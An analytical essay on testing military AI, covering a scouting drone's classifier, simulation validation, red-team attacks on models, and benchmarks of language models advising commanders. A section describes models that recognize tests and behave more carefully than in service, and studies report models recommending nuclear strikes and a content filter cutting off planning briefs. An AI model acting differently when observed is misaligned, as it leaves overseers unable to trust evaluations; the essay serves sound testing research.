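Combinatorial testing chooses a few combinations that between them cover every interaction of a given size. For the five conditions above, six combinations are enough to include every possible pair of states:

| Combination | Light | Air | Room | Rifle | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Bare | Open | One |
| 2 | Dark | Clear | Bare | Partly hidden | Several |
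| 3 | Dark | Smoke | Bare | Open | Several |
| 4 | Dark | Smoke | Cluttered | Open | One |
| 5 | Day | Smoke | Cluttered | Partly hidden | One |
| 6 | Day | Clear | Cluttered | Partly hidden | Several |

Testers could now run 50 trials in each combination. If there were no failures, the upper bound on that combination's failure rate would be about 6% instead of 28%. The reduction in combinations to test grows quickly with the number of conditions. For thirty two-state conditions, eight combinations cover every pair of states for any two conditions.

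Testing only the six combinations assumes that no failure requires more than two conditions to coincide. None of the six includes a partly hidden rifle in a dark, smoky room, so the tests won't reveal a failure that occurs only there. Covering every set of three conditions takes ten combinations, and with 30 clean trials each the limit goes back up to 9.5%. Testers also need to repeat each combination, because a classifier that misses a fifth of rifles in one of them will often pass a single trial. In ordinary software, one trial per combination may be enough, because a fault usually appears every time the conditions for it occur.

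Adaptive sampling uses early results to decide where to test next. Suppose the classifier nearly always recognizes a rifle at 10 metres and nearly always misses it at 50. Testers can try 30 metres, then 20 or 40 depending on the result, and soon find the distance at which its performance drops sharply. The Department of Defense guidebook describes tools that do this automatically in simulation by looking for points where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the output.

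Adaptive testing works well if performance declines steadily with distance, but it can miss an isolated weakness, such as a particular wallpaper that confuses the classifier at 15 metres. Testers also need to report adaptive results carefully, because the trials concentrate on hard cases. A drone that fails 40% of trials near the boundary will not necessarily fail 40% of missions, so testers have to reweight the results before estimating a failure rate for use.

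Simulation seems to offer the largest saving. A million clean simulated trials bound the failure rate at about three in a million, but only inside the simulation. For the real drone, a cautious calculation has to allow for missions in which the simulation gets the outcome wrong:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of missions where simulation and reality disagree

This holds if the simulated missions occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose testers repeat 60 of the missions live and the results match the simulation every time. The share of all missions where the two differ could still be nearly 5%, so the upper limit on the real failure rate is also about 5%. Running 60 live trials without a failure would have given the same limit with no simulation.

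Simulation therefore can't establish a very low failure rate unless testers also assume that it is accurate in conditions where they haven't checked it against reality. That assumption is reasonable for the drone's flight path, which follows well-known physics, but much less so for the behaviour of frightened people in a corridor. Simulation is more dependable for finding failures. If the simulated drone flies into mirrors, testers can use a few live flights to check whether the real one does too.

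Bayesian statistics, which the guidebook also recommends, make such assumptions explicit. If testers decide that ten simulated trials are worth one live trial, for example, then 1,000 clean simulated trials and 200 clean live ones give roughly the same limit as 300 clean live ones. But somebody has to justify that ratio, and people running a late programme will be tempted to give simulated trials too much weight.

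Engineers can also reduce what the tests must prove by adding runtime assurance, a simpler, checked component that monitors the complex software during operation and takes over when the system is about to cross a limit. According to the Department of Defense, a validated component of this kind reduces the evidence required for the rest of the system and lets testers try riskier manoeuvres without losing the vehicle. This suits limits that the component can measure, such as staying inside the building, but enforcing the rule against attacking unarmed people would require a better classifier.

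### Checking the simulation

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what it is used to test. One that represents walls accurately but lighting crudely may be suitable for testing whether the drone hits furniture, but not whether it recognizes rifles. Testers therefore start by writing down what they need to learn from the simulation. They then verify it, checking that the programmers built it as specified, and validate it, checking that it represents the real world well enough for that purpose. Finally, an authority accredits it, or formally accepts it for that use. The Department of Defense manual requires all three steps for simulations that support operational testing.

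Testers validate a simulation mostly by flying a mission live, recreating it in the simulation with the same software, and comparing the results. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the mean. If the real drone first detects people at distances of between 10 and 50 metres and the simulated one always does so at 30, the means may match, but a squad relying on the simulation would not expect the drone to get as close as 10 metres to a gunman before detecting him.

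Testers should also look for patterns in the differences between simulated and live flights. Small errors in both directions are probably harmless, but a simulated drone that always does better than the real one in smoke suggests that the simulated smoke is too thin. After programmers correct the smoke to fit the live flights, testers need new live flights to check the correction, preferably in a building the programmers have not seen.

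Some errors arise from the interaction between systems. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that two widely used simulation engines, Unity and Unreal Engine, handle rotation differently, which complicates connecting them. It also recommends that the government own its simulations, so that a developer doesn't test its product in a simulation it built itself.

Synthetic data, such as computer-generated pictures of armed people, raise similar problems. They are valuable where real pictures are scarce or too difficult to collect, as the National Academies pointed out, but they contain only the variety built into the generator. If every synthetic rifle has slightly sharper edges than its surroundings, a classifier trained on these pictures may learn to look for sharp edges. It will then score extremely well on test pictures from the same generator, even if it misses real rifles. Mistaken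 intelligence about an enemy's uniforms would have the same effect, since the mistake would appear in both the training and the test pictures.

Mixing real and synthetic pictures can hide a high error rate on the real ones. If a classifier makes errors on 1% of 9,000 synthetic pictures and 20% of 1,000 real ones, its overall error rate is 2.9%. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately. The manual requires test plans to define which data are real and which are synthetic, though it allows both in the independent set. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* is stricter, preferring data from actual conditions when the risks of using a weapon are especially high.

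### Opponents who choose the conditions

The calculations so far assume that missions resemble the trials, but opponents will try to make them differ. Suppose the classifier misses every rifle wrapped in cloth and 1% of all other rifles. If 1% of the rifles in the trials are wrapped, it misses about 2% overall, which may look excellent. Once opponents discover the weakness, they can wrap all their rifles, and the classifier will miss every one.

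The test result was correct, but it was an average weighted by how often each condition occurred in the trials, and in war the opponent can change how often each one occurs. More trials of the same kind would only measure that irrelevant average more precisely. A tester who wants to know how the drone will perform against a capable opponent has to look for the worst condition that the opponent could create with few resources.

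Adversarial testing gives a separate team the task of making the system fail. The test plan should specify what the team knows about the system, what equipment it has and how long it may try. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense manual requires tests that include attempts to deceive the model, corrupt its data, or learn about it by questioning it. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) emphasizes teams that try to fool a system into violating the law of war. Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, so he has an interest in more testing, but he makes the useful point that the weaknesses such a team finds can show operators when to distrust the system.

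The easiest method that worked, and what it required, is more informative to report than a failure rate, which is a poor measure when the team was trying to cause failures. A weakness that takes a stolen copy of the software and a month of work to exploit is much less alarming than one that takes a bedsheet. If the team finds nothing, testers have learned only that people with that much knowledge, time and imagination found nothing, and opponents who capture a drone will have more of all three.

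### Gaps between tests and use

DARPA's work on AI for aerial dogfights is a well-known example of the gap between simulation and flight. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports an account of it by Josh Wallin of CNAS, a Washington think tank. In simulation, the AI easily beat a human pilot. The team then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot aboard, who could switch it off and take control. Many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led the pilots to switch off the AI and end the test.

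Wallin's account of these trials has no figures for how often the pilots intervened. It is also unclear from the account whether the software was at fault for manoeuvres that were dangerous in a real aircraft, or the pilots for stopping manoeuvres that were safe but alarming. Either way, the simulation measured whether the program won, while the flights also depended on whether a person would let it continue. Wallin recommends involving operators early in development and testing, instead of waiting for operational tests.

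CNAS (2025) concludes more generally that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. Testers should therefore revise their measures as they learn. For example, the drone's developer might make the classifier more accurate by having it observe each person for longer, but squads might then stop using the drone because they have to wait in the stairwell.

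When testers have figures from both settings, they still have to rule out luck. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of held-out pictures and on five of 60 people in live trials, or about 8%. If its true error rate were still 5%, luck alone would produce five or more errors in about 18% of 60-person tests, so there may be no real gap. Nine errors would suggest a real gap, because luck would produce nine or more only about 0.3% of the time. Small live tests can therefore detect a large drop in performance but not a modest one.

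Testing also can't make a system distinguish vehicles that look the same in its images. Callahan describes an AI system that monitors a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type used by both civilians and irregular fighters. He argues that tests with thousands of ambiguous cases can validate such a system's ability to tell civilian vehicles from military targets with very high confidence. This seems too optimistic. If the pictures contain nothing that distinguishes the two, and half the trucks are civilian, the best possible classifier will be right half the time. Tests with ambiguous cases can still show whether the system reports that it is uncertain. Testers should include such cases and count a confident label as an error even if it is right.

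*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) argues that real-world testing of self-driving cars has been essential for exposing hidden ways of failing, and that testing weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. It calls for governments to invest in physical test ranges for AI. The comparison with cars probably understates the military problem. A car company can test on the streets where its cars will drive, but a test range only imitates a battlefield, and the people on it are not fighting for their lives.

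Armed forces could borrow a method from some carmakers, which record the moments when the driving software and the human driver disagree. A drone's classifier could run during ordinary patrols without showing its output, while soldiers identify people for themselves, and engineers could then study each disagreement. This would provide realistic images without letting the classifier influence anyone. But the soldiers may be wrong, so someone would have to establish the correct label afterwards. The National Academies warned that units at the front often lack the bandwidth to send such data home.

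### Cost, secrecy and delay

Realistic tests are expensive partly because they put valuable equipment at risk. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the same software on cheaper vehicles first. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a progression from simulated physics to small uncrewed aircraft and then to modified fighters, and says that even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful data. Results from a substitute apply only to the extent that it resembles the final system, so tests on a slow aircraft may show whether the software plans sensible routes but not whether it reacts fast enough in a jet.

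CNAS also wants the Pentagon to adapt its test-safety rules for uncrewed vehicles, because a crash endangers different people when nobody is aboard. This could make tests faster and cheaper, provided the rules still protect the test team and anyone living near the range.

Secrecy makes testing harder. Developers may refuse to release the software or interface details that a government simulation needs unless the contract requires it. Under the manual, testers therefore work on the contract terms in advance to obtain access to the training data and models. Realistic data about enemy equipment are scarce, and the most realistic are often the most secret. A list of conditions in which the drone fails would help every squad that uses it, but also every opponent who obtains the list. Withholding it from operators would defeat much of the purpose of testing. A sensible compromise is to tell operators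 which conditions to avoid while restricting the details of how the adversarial team exploited them.

Testing does harm when it delays a system that would save lives. The magazine also reports Wallin's worry that the Pentagon will get bogged down in process by treating all AI alike, when software for personnel records needs very different tests from a weapon. Suppose the drone would prevent one death a month among soldiers searching buildings. Three more months of tests would then allow three deaths. The tests would still be worthwhile if they had, say, a 10% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, because they would prevent five deaths on average.

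This argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on figures that nobody has before the tests. Operational tests have to establish whether the drone saves a life each month, and its advocates will usually be quicker to offer an estimate than its critics. Adding up deaths also treats soldiers and civilians alike, although delay mostly harms soldiers and a false alarm may harm civilians.

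Competition between states gives the argument for speed more influence than it deserves. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that states which feel threatened by a rival's AI may field their own weapons without rigorous testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, similarly warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine that forces that rush a system out to beat China may discover on the battlefield that it does not work as intended. He also thinks that AI will become outdated without frequent updates, which is a separate argument against a single long test campaign, since the tested version may be obsolete by the end.

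A less drastic choice is to field part of a system while continuing to test the rest. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* supports this, quoting a 2021 proposal by Wojton and colleagues that compares it to how hospitals gradually give trainee doctors more freedom. The squad could receive the scouting drone first, for use in lit buildings without smoke, and gain some of the benefit immediately. The drone's missions would also provide evidence about the classifier that no test range could. But if the squad leader corrects the drone's mistakes and nobody records the corrections, hundreds of successful missions will make the classifier look ready for the armed version, even though much of the success was due to the squad leader.

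## Testing language models that advise commanders

The methods for testing the drone's classifier don't transfer easily to a language model that advises a headquarters, because the model writes pages of prose instead of a label that testers can mark right or wrong. Suppose a division has to evacuate civilians from a port while a hostile navy gathers offshore. Its staff gives a model a dozen documents, including orders, intelligence reports and a legal annex, and asks for a brief that sets out the problem for the commander.

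Language models are difficult to test partly because they can answer the same request differently each time. Unlike the classifier, a language model builds its text in small pieces and normally picks each one at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, but the answer can still change if another officer words the request differently.

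A language model's answer may also sound right and be wrong. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain that these models learn what is statistically plausible, which may not be true. In their example, a question states that a surgeon is a boy's father and then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A model answered that the surgeon was his mother, because a similar riddle with that answer is common on the web. A model briefing a commander on a crisis that closely resembles a famous one could make the same kind of mistake.

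Experts often disagree about the right answer too. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), four qualified military planners marked the same 190 points in model-written briefs. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they split two against two on 26 points.

### A procedure for testing staff tools

Testers first have to define the staff task narrowly enough to grade the model's answers, and "help with planning" is too broad. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose mission analysis, the step in US joint planning where a staff works out its tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a solution.

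The next requirement is a set of scenarios with expert reference answers. A single model answer works badly, because there are many ways to write a good brief, so MA-Bench uses checklists. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that are incomplete and partly contradictory, along with 1,257 pass-or-fail items. One item asks whether the brief recognizes the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for a regime change that nobody has yet approved. Other items describe specific mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident attribution as a confirmed fact. The score is:

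score = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) ÷ weight of all requirements

Critical requirements and critical mistakes both have a weight of 9, and lesser ones have lower weights. Meeting one more critical requirement can therefore cancel out a critical mistake in a brief's score. That is acceptable for ranking models, but a good paragraph on logistics doesn't make up for an unlawful order, so testers should report critical mistakes separately.

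Marking every brief by hand would have taken more than 100,000 verdicts, so another language model did the marking. Where the experts had a majority view, the model agreed with it on 78% of the sampled verdicts, but on only 64% of the 22 about the most serious mistakes, so people should probably make those verdicts themselves.

Testers then run each prompt several times, and have several officers reword it without changing its meaning. If the model chooses from a list, they should also shuffle the options. The simplest measure of consistency is:

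full agreement = prompts where every run gives the same answer ÷ all prompts

This depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that chooses between two options and picks its favourite 90% of the time will show full agreement on 82% of prompts with two runs, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. Krippendorff's alpha, a more elaborate measure, corrects for the agreement that luck would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

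Alpha becomes unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that one model's alpha was about zero even though its five runs agreed on almost every question about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons.

Free text needs another measure. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used:

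inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of answers

Software scores how much two answers differ by comparing the meanings of their words in context. To interpret the scores, the researchers altered some ordinary texts. The average inconsistency was 0.08 when they swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when they reordered words and sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning but kept the form. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning. Changing one word in a long brief may barely affect the score, even if it turns "hold fire" into "open fire", so testers should also list the decisions in each answer and compare those.

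Some parts of a brief need more consistency than others. If two runs of a model give different numbers of enemy ships, at least one is wrong, but if they propose different evacuation routes, both may be good, and the staff might want to see both. A model can also be consistent and still give poor advice, for example by recommending an attack in every situation.

Factual support needs its own check:

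support rate = factual claims that the documents support ÷ all factual claims

Only a marker who has read the documents can calculate the support rate. MA-Bench's automatic marker saw the brief and the checklist but not the documents, so it could miss an invented ship that no checklist item mentions. The support rate also has to be very high, because if each of 30 claims has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one is wrong. Stadelmann and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for batches of images. Testers need the checklist as well, because a short, cautious brief can score well on support while leaving out most of what matters.

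The last step is to compare staffs with and without the tool. Testers assign teams at random, give them the same scenarios, and have the briefs scored by markers who don't know which teams used it. They also record the total working time, including time spent checking the model's work. This comparison is the most important step because it measures the advice that commanders would receive. A mediocre model may help a good staff, or may make it worse through automation bias.

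This step also takes the most staff time. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a planning team takes a week or more to write one brief, so a trial with twenty teams would use at least twenty team-weeks. A trial that small would detect only large differences. None of the experiments described below included such a trial.

### The 2024 crisis simulations

Three experiments published in 2024 shaped much of the later debate. All three used models that developers have since replaced, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

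*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios. To measure escalation, they gave each action a weight, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

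All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole simulation. In the neutral scenario, where no country had attacked another, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Only 0.2% of its actions were nuclear escalations, but with eight countries acting over 14 turns, this meant about one per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions in any scenario. GPT-4-Base took about 20 per simulation, which suggests that the training GPT-4 received after the base stage matters a great deal.

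Most of the increases in escalation between the start and end of the simulations were not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence that the models escalated steadily. The models also acted without human supervision, whereas an officer can reject a staff tool's advice. Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game. The study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison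 was more likely to miss real differences than it would have been with several hundred.

Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the humans on the most actions, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels. It fired more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The simulated teams were a poor substitute for people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the players did.

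Shrivastava and colleagues used a similar crisis but let five models answer in their own words. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair, then repeated this 20 times. All five models scored above the 0.25 threshold. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, and the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the fleet.

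When the researchers set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the models' answers still varied. For most of the models tested this way, the answers varied about as much as answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2. That is much less than at the usual setting of 1, but more than the researchers would expect between answers with the same meaning. A procurement official should therefore not accept a demonstration in which one prompt gives the same answer ten times as proof that a model is consistent.

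### Results from newer models

Newer models write far better, but 2026 studies still find that their decisions depend on details that should matter little. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action.

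GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It never chose full strategic nuclear war, but reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because there were so few games and the scenarios with deadlines differed from those without. The difference in nuclear use is still large enough that testers should vary the time limit in any scenario they use.

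The experiment by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and Scale AI, was much larger. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied the country and framing to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times by choosing from fixed options shown in random order. In escalation scenarios, a model's five answers all matched on only 43% of prompts. This rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

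Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. Across all the models, the rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the prompt named North Korea as the country to advise and 10% when it named the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and the models' answers often cited them. A headquarters that uses such a model to forecast an enemy's behaviour would need to know whether a difference reflects doctrine or only the enemy's reputation in the training data.

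The language of a prompt can affect a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the last move of a game in which one side can launch nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Claude's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs, but adding an instruction to do all its thinking and writing in English, which a tester might easily have dismissed as harmless, raised this to 93%.

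The port evacuation is closer to the work that MA-Bench tests. The best of the 20 models tested, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the checklist items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the models' briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answers were stated in a single document, but only 33% of those that called for an inference. About 60% of the failures were complete omissions. Changing how much reasoning a model did before answering changed its score by at most 0.08, in no consistent direction.

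For a busy staff, omissions may be harder to catch than errors. An officer who reads that the enemy has nine ships can check the number, but a fluent brief gives no sign that a paragraph about fuel is missing. The content filter on one of the tested models, Claude Fable 5.1, also cut off every brief on one scenario and four of the five on another. A division that relied on this model might discover the problem only during the evacuation.

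The 62% is hard to interpret because no human planners took the same test. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in military testing, although it released the documents, briefs and verdicts for others to check.

### What a simulated crisis can establish

Three of these experiments included GPT-5.2, and their results differ enormously:

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
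| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions about many crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Last move, opponent can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

These rates depend largely on the situations the researchers chose, so none of them estimates how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real commander. Touchent made launching the surest way to win and left civilians out of the prompt to see whether the model would hold back anyway. A game also allows nuclear use on any of a dozen or more turns, while a multiple-choice question allows it only once.

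The fixed options exclude much of what a good adviser does, such as asking for more information or proposing a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. A simulation without a human staff also cannot show whether officers would follow, improve or ignore the advice.

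Crisis simulations are much better at revealing weaknesses. One unprovoked nuclear attack in a simulation shows that a model can recommend one, however often it would do so in real use. If adding a deadline or changing the language reverses the advice, the staff knows to ask the question in several ways. Simulations can also compare two models under the same conditions, though the ranking may not hold under others. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the less forceful models on the nuclear escalation questions but declined arms-control cooperation more often than most.

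### Models that recognize tests

Some recent models can distinguish a test from real use. The clues include invented country names, neatly numbered options and instructions to answer in a format that software can score. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects these clues, its test results will be better than its performance in service.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of the scenarios it recognizes as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognizes every test scenario, testers will measure a rate of 1%, however many scenarios they run.

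Touchent, who works at the French research institute Inria, found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. This shows that behaviour in a game may not carry over to a direct request. The game made the models more willing to recommend a strike, so an artificial test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. The result doesn't show that the models can detect a disguised test, because he told them it was a game.

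Rivera and colleagues tried to keep the models from recognizing the test by telling them that their actions would have real-world consequences and not mentioning a simulation. But they named the countries after colours, which a more capable model might take as a sign of a test. Testers can do better by using the headquarters' own document formats and mixing test requests into a day of ordinary work. They can also remove the clues one at a time and see whether the answers change. None of this proves that a model hasn't recognized the test, so the staff should keep checking samples of its work after it enters service.

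### Better staff work or only faster drafts

Supporters expect language models to help military staffs work faster and better. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual argument that models can take in more data than people, process it faster, and generate ideas without human bias or emotion. Rivera and colleagues report that US Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who took part in Pentagon trials of five models in 2023, told Bloomberg that the technology "could be deployed by the military in the very near term".

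The claim about speed is plausible for drafting. But the longest set of documents in MA-Bench is about 40,000 words, which one officer could read in roughly three hours. If a team still needs a week to write the brief, it presumably spends most of that time working out what the documents imply, the task on which the models did worst. A model that drafts in minutes will save much less than a week if the staff has to repeat that work to find what the draft left out.

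The claim about bias is weaker. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that models absorb the biases in their training data. A lack of emotion also didn't prevent escalation in the simulations.

Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons because it introduces uncontrolled randomness and lacks reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check itself. She calls for strict testing and governance instead of an outright ban on AI in weapons. Her argument is persuasive for a system that attacks without another human decision, but less so for staff work, where an officer with enough time can discard a bad draft. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a middle position, that language models are useful in decision support only as aids to human operators.

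Staff could use language models cautiously by writing their brief first and then asking a model what is missing. The model's omissions would then do less harm, and each valid point it added would improve the brief. This approach would lose much of the promised speed, and the staff would still have to reject bad suggestions. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for an evacuation plan, but probably not for a routine fuel report.

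### Narrow tools and general assistants

The choice of tool affects how much testers can establish. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes two military examples. MilChat is a small model fine-tuned on military data to answer questions about enemy equipment offline. COA-GPT drafts courses of action within seconds from a mission description in text or images.

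Testers can give MilChat thousands of questions with known answers, such as the range of a missile, and report an error rate for each type of equipment. COA-GPT has a defined task but no known answers to check against, so testing it requires expert checklists and trials with staffs. A general assistant's operating envelope covers whatever its users ask, and they may ask it to translate a letter, summarize a legal annex or recommend a strike. Good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence of how it will perform on the others.

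Developers can also build a narrower tool around a general model. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner that divides the work among several software agents and checks hard constraints before carrying out a plan. In its developers' own evaluation, mission success was 19.4% higher than with a language model that planned in a single step. Such checks suit rules that software can calculate, such as whether a ship has enough fuel to reach port, but they can't establish whether an evacuation will look like an invasion to the other side.

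Narrow tools also have drawbacks. An equipment assistant won't flag a contradiction between the legal annex and the orders, though a general assistant might. A narrow tool stays narrow only if it rejects questions outside its task, which testers can check by asking some. Test results apply to the version, instructions and documents that were tested, so the headquarters needs a contract that prevents the developer from changing the model without notice. Militaries should prefer fixed tools with a defined task for work that could influence an attack, and use general assistants only for work that an officer can check quickly against the original documents.

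## Helping operators and commanders understand the system

An officer can check a language model's brief against the original documents, but the squad leader has about ten seconds to judge an alert on a tablet. Suppose the drone's classifier gives a 91% probability that a man in a dim corridor is armed, when he is actually leaning on a metal crutch. The squad leader might catch the mistake with a model simple enough to inspect, an explanation method added to a complex model, or squad training on when the drone fails.

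### One alert and three kinds of help

One example of a model simple enough to inspect is a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions might be whether the man is holding something longer than 60 centimetres, whether it is darker than the wall behind him, and whether one end is near his shoulder. If all three answers are yes, the tree labels him "armed". The squad leader can read the answers and see that a crutch would also meet all three conditions. The answers explain the label exactly because the tree is the model itself, whereas a surrogate only approximates the model.

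But a camera supplies pixels, so a trained model still has to find and measure the object, and the squad leader can't inspect how it does so. A short tree may also make more errors. Suppose it finds 85% of armed people instead of 95%, and wrongly flags 4% of unarmed people instead of 2%. Among the 10,000 people in the apartment block, it would miss ten more gunmen and raise 396 false alerts instead of 198. The squad leader would have to recognize half of those alerts as false to bring the number back to 198. However, Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article by the law professor Scott Sullivan, notes that opaque models may or may not outperform explainable ones, so developers should measure the difference for each task.

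An explanation method leaves the complex classifier in place. One common kind produces a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that affected the label. To make one, software can cover a small square of the picture in grey, run the classifier again and record the change:

importance of a square = probability with the whole picture − probability with that square covered

If covering the middle of the crutch cuts the probability of "armed" from 91% to 30%, the square over it scores 61 points and turns red. Covering the man's face might change the probability by only one point, so that square stays clear. A grid of 20 by 20 squares needs 400 runs, which take four seconds on a computer that does 100 runs a second.

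The squad leader then sees a red streak along a long object at the man's side, where a rifle would be. The map correctly shows that this part of the picture affected the label. Although this looks like confirmation, the map doesn't show whether the object is a rifle, which the squad leader needs to know.

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from a paper by Rudin in which software produced two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One map showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute, but they looked almost the same. A similar problem arises with the drone, because its probabilities for "armed" and "unarmed" add up to 100%. Covering a square of the image changes both by the same amount in opposite directions, so a map coloured by the size of the change is identical for both labels.

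A heat map can also misrepresent the classifier. The training pictures had no grey squares in them, so part of the change in its output may be a response to the square itself. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, add in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explainability in object detection depends heavily on the model, its training data and the setting, and often degrades when the data shift. If they are right, the explanations will be worst in unfamiliar buildings, where the squad most needs good ones.

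In training exercises, the squad has seen the drone flag brooms and pipes in poor light, and an instructor has told them that only 30 of 100 such alerts were right. The squad leader notices the dim corridor and sends the drone closer for another look. This requires no extra computing and takes a second or two. But training doesn't explain this particular alert or show which 30 alerts are right, and it fails if the squad has never met the condition that misleads the drone.

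### Experiments on explanations

DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded research from 2017 to 2021 on models that are easier to explain, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to create AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust.

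The final experiment in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) paired people with an AI helper in a small game built inside the strategy video game StarCraft II. The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about the AI when they played alone, with the helper, and with the helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. Players could select any of the helper's past actions for analysis. They could also choose when to use the helper, which gave them a strong reason to learn its weaknesses.

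This tests explanations far better than asking people whether they like them. But if everyone plays the three versions in that order, practice may explain part of any improvement in the last. A fair comparison needs another group that plays a third round without explanations. The team counted bad mental models, or users' mistaken ideas about how an AI works, among the programme's main challenges. Another DARPA-funded team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best.

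In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether a model that people can read in full avoids these difficulties. They used formal specifications, which are rules written in exact logic. A rule for the drone might be "at every moment of the next 120 seconds, stay at least half a metre from any wall".

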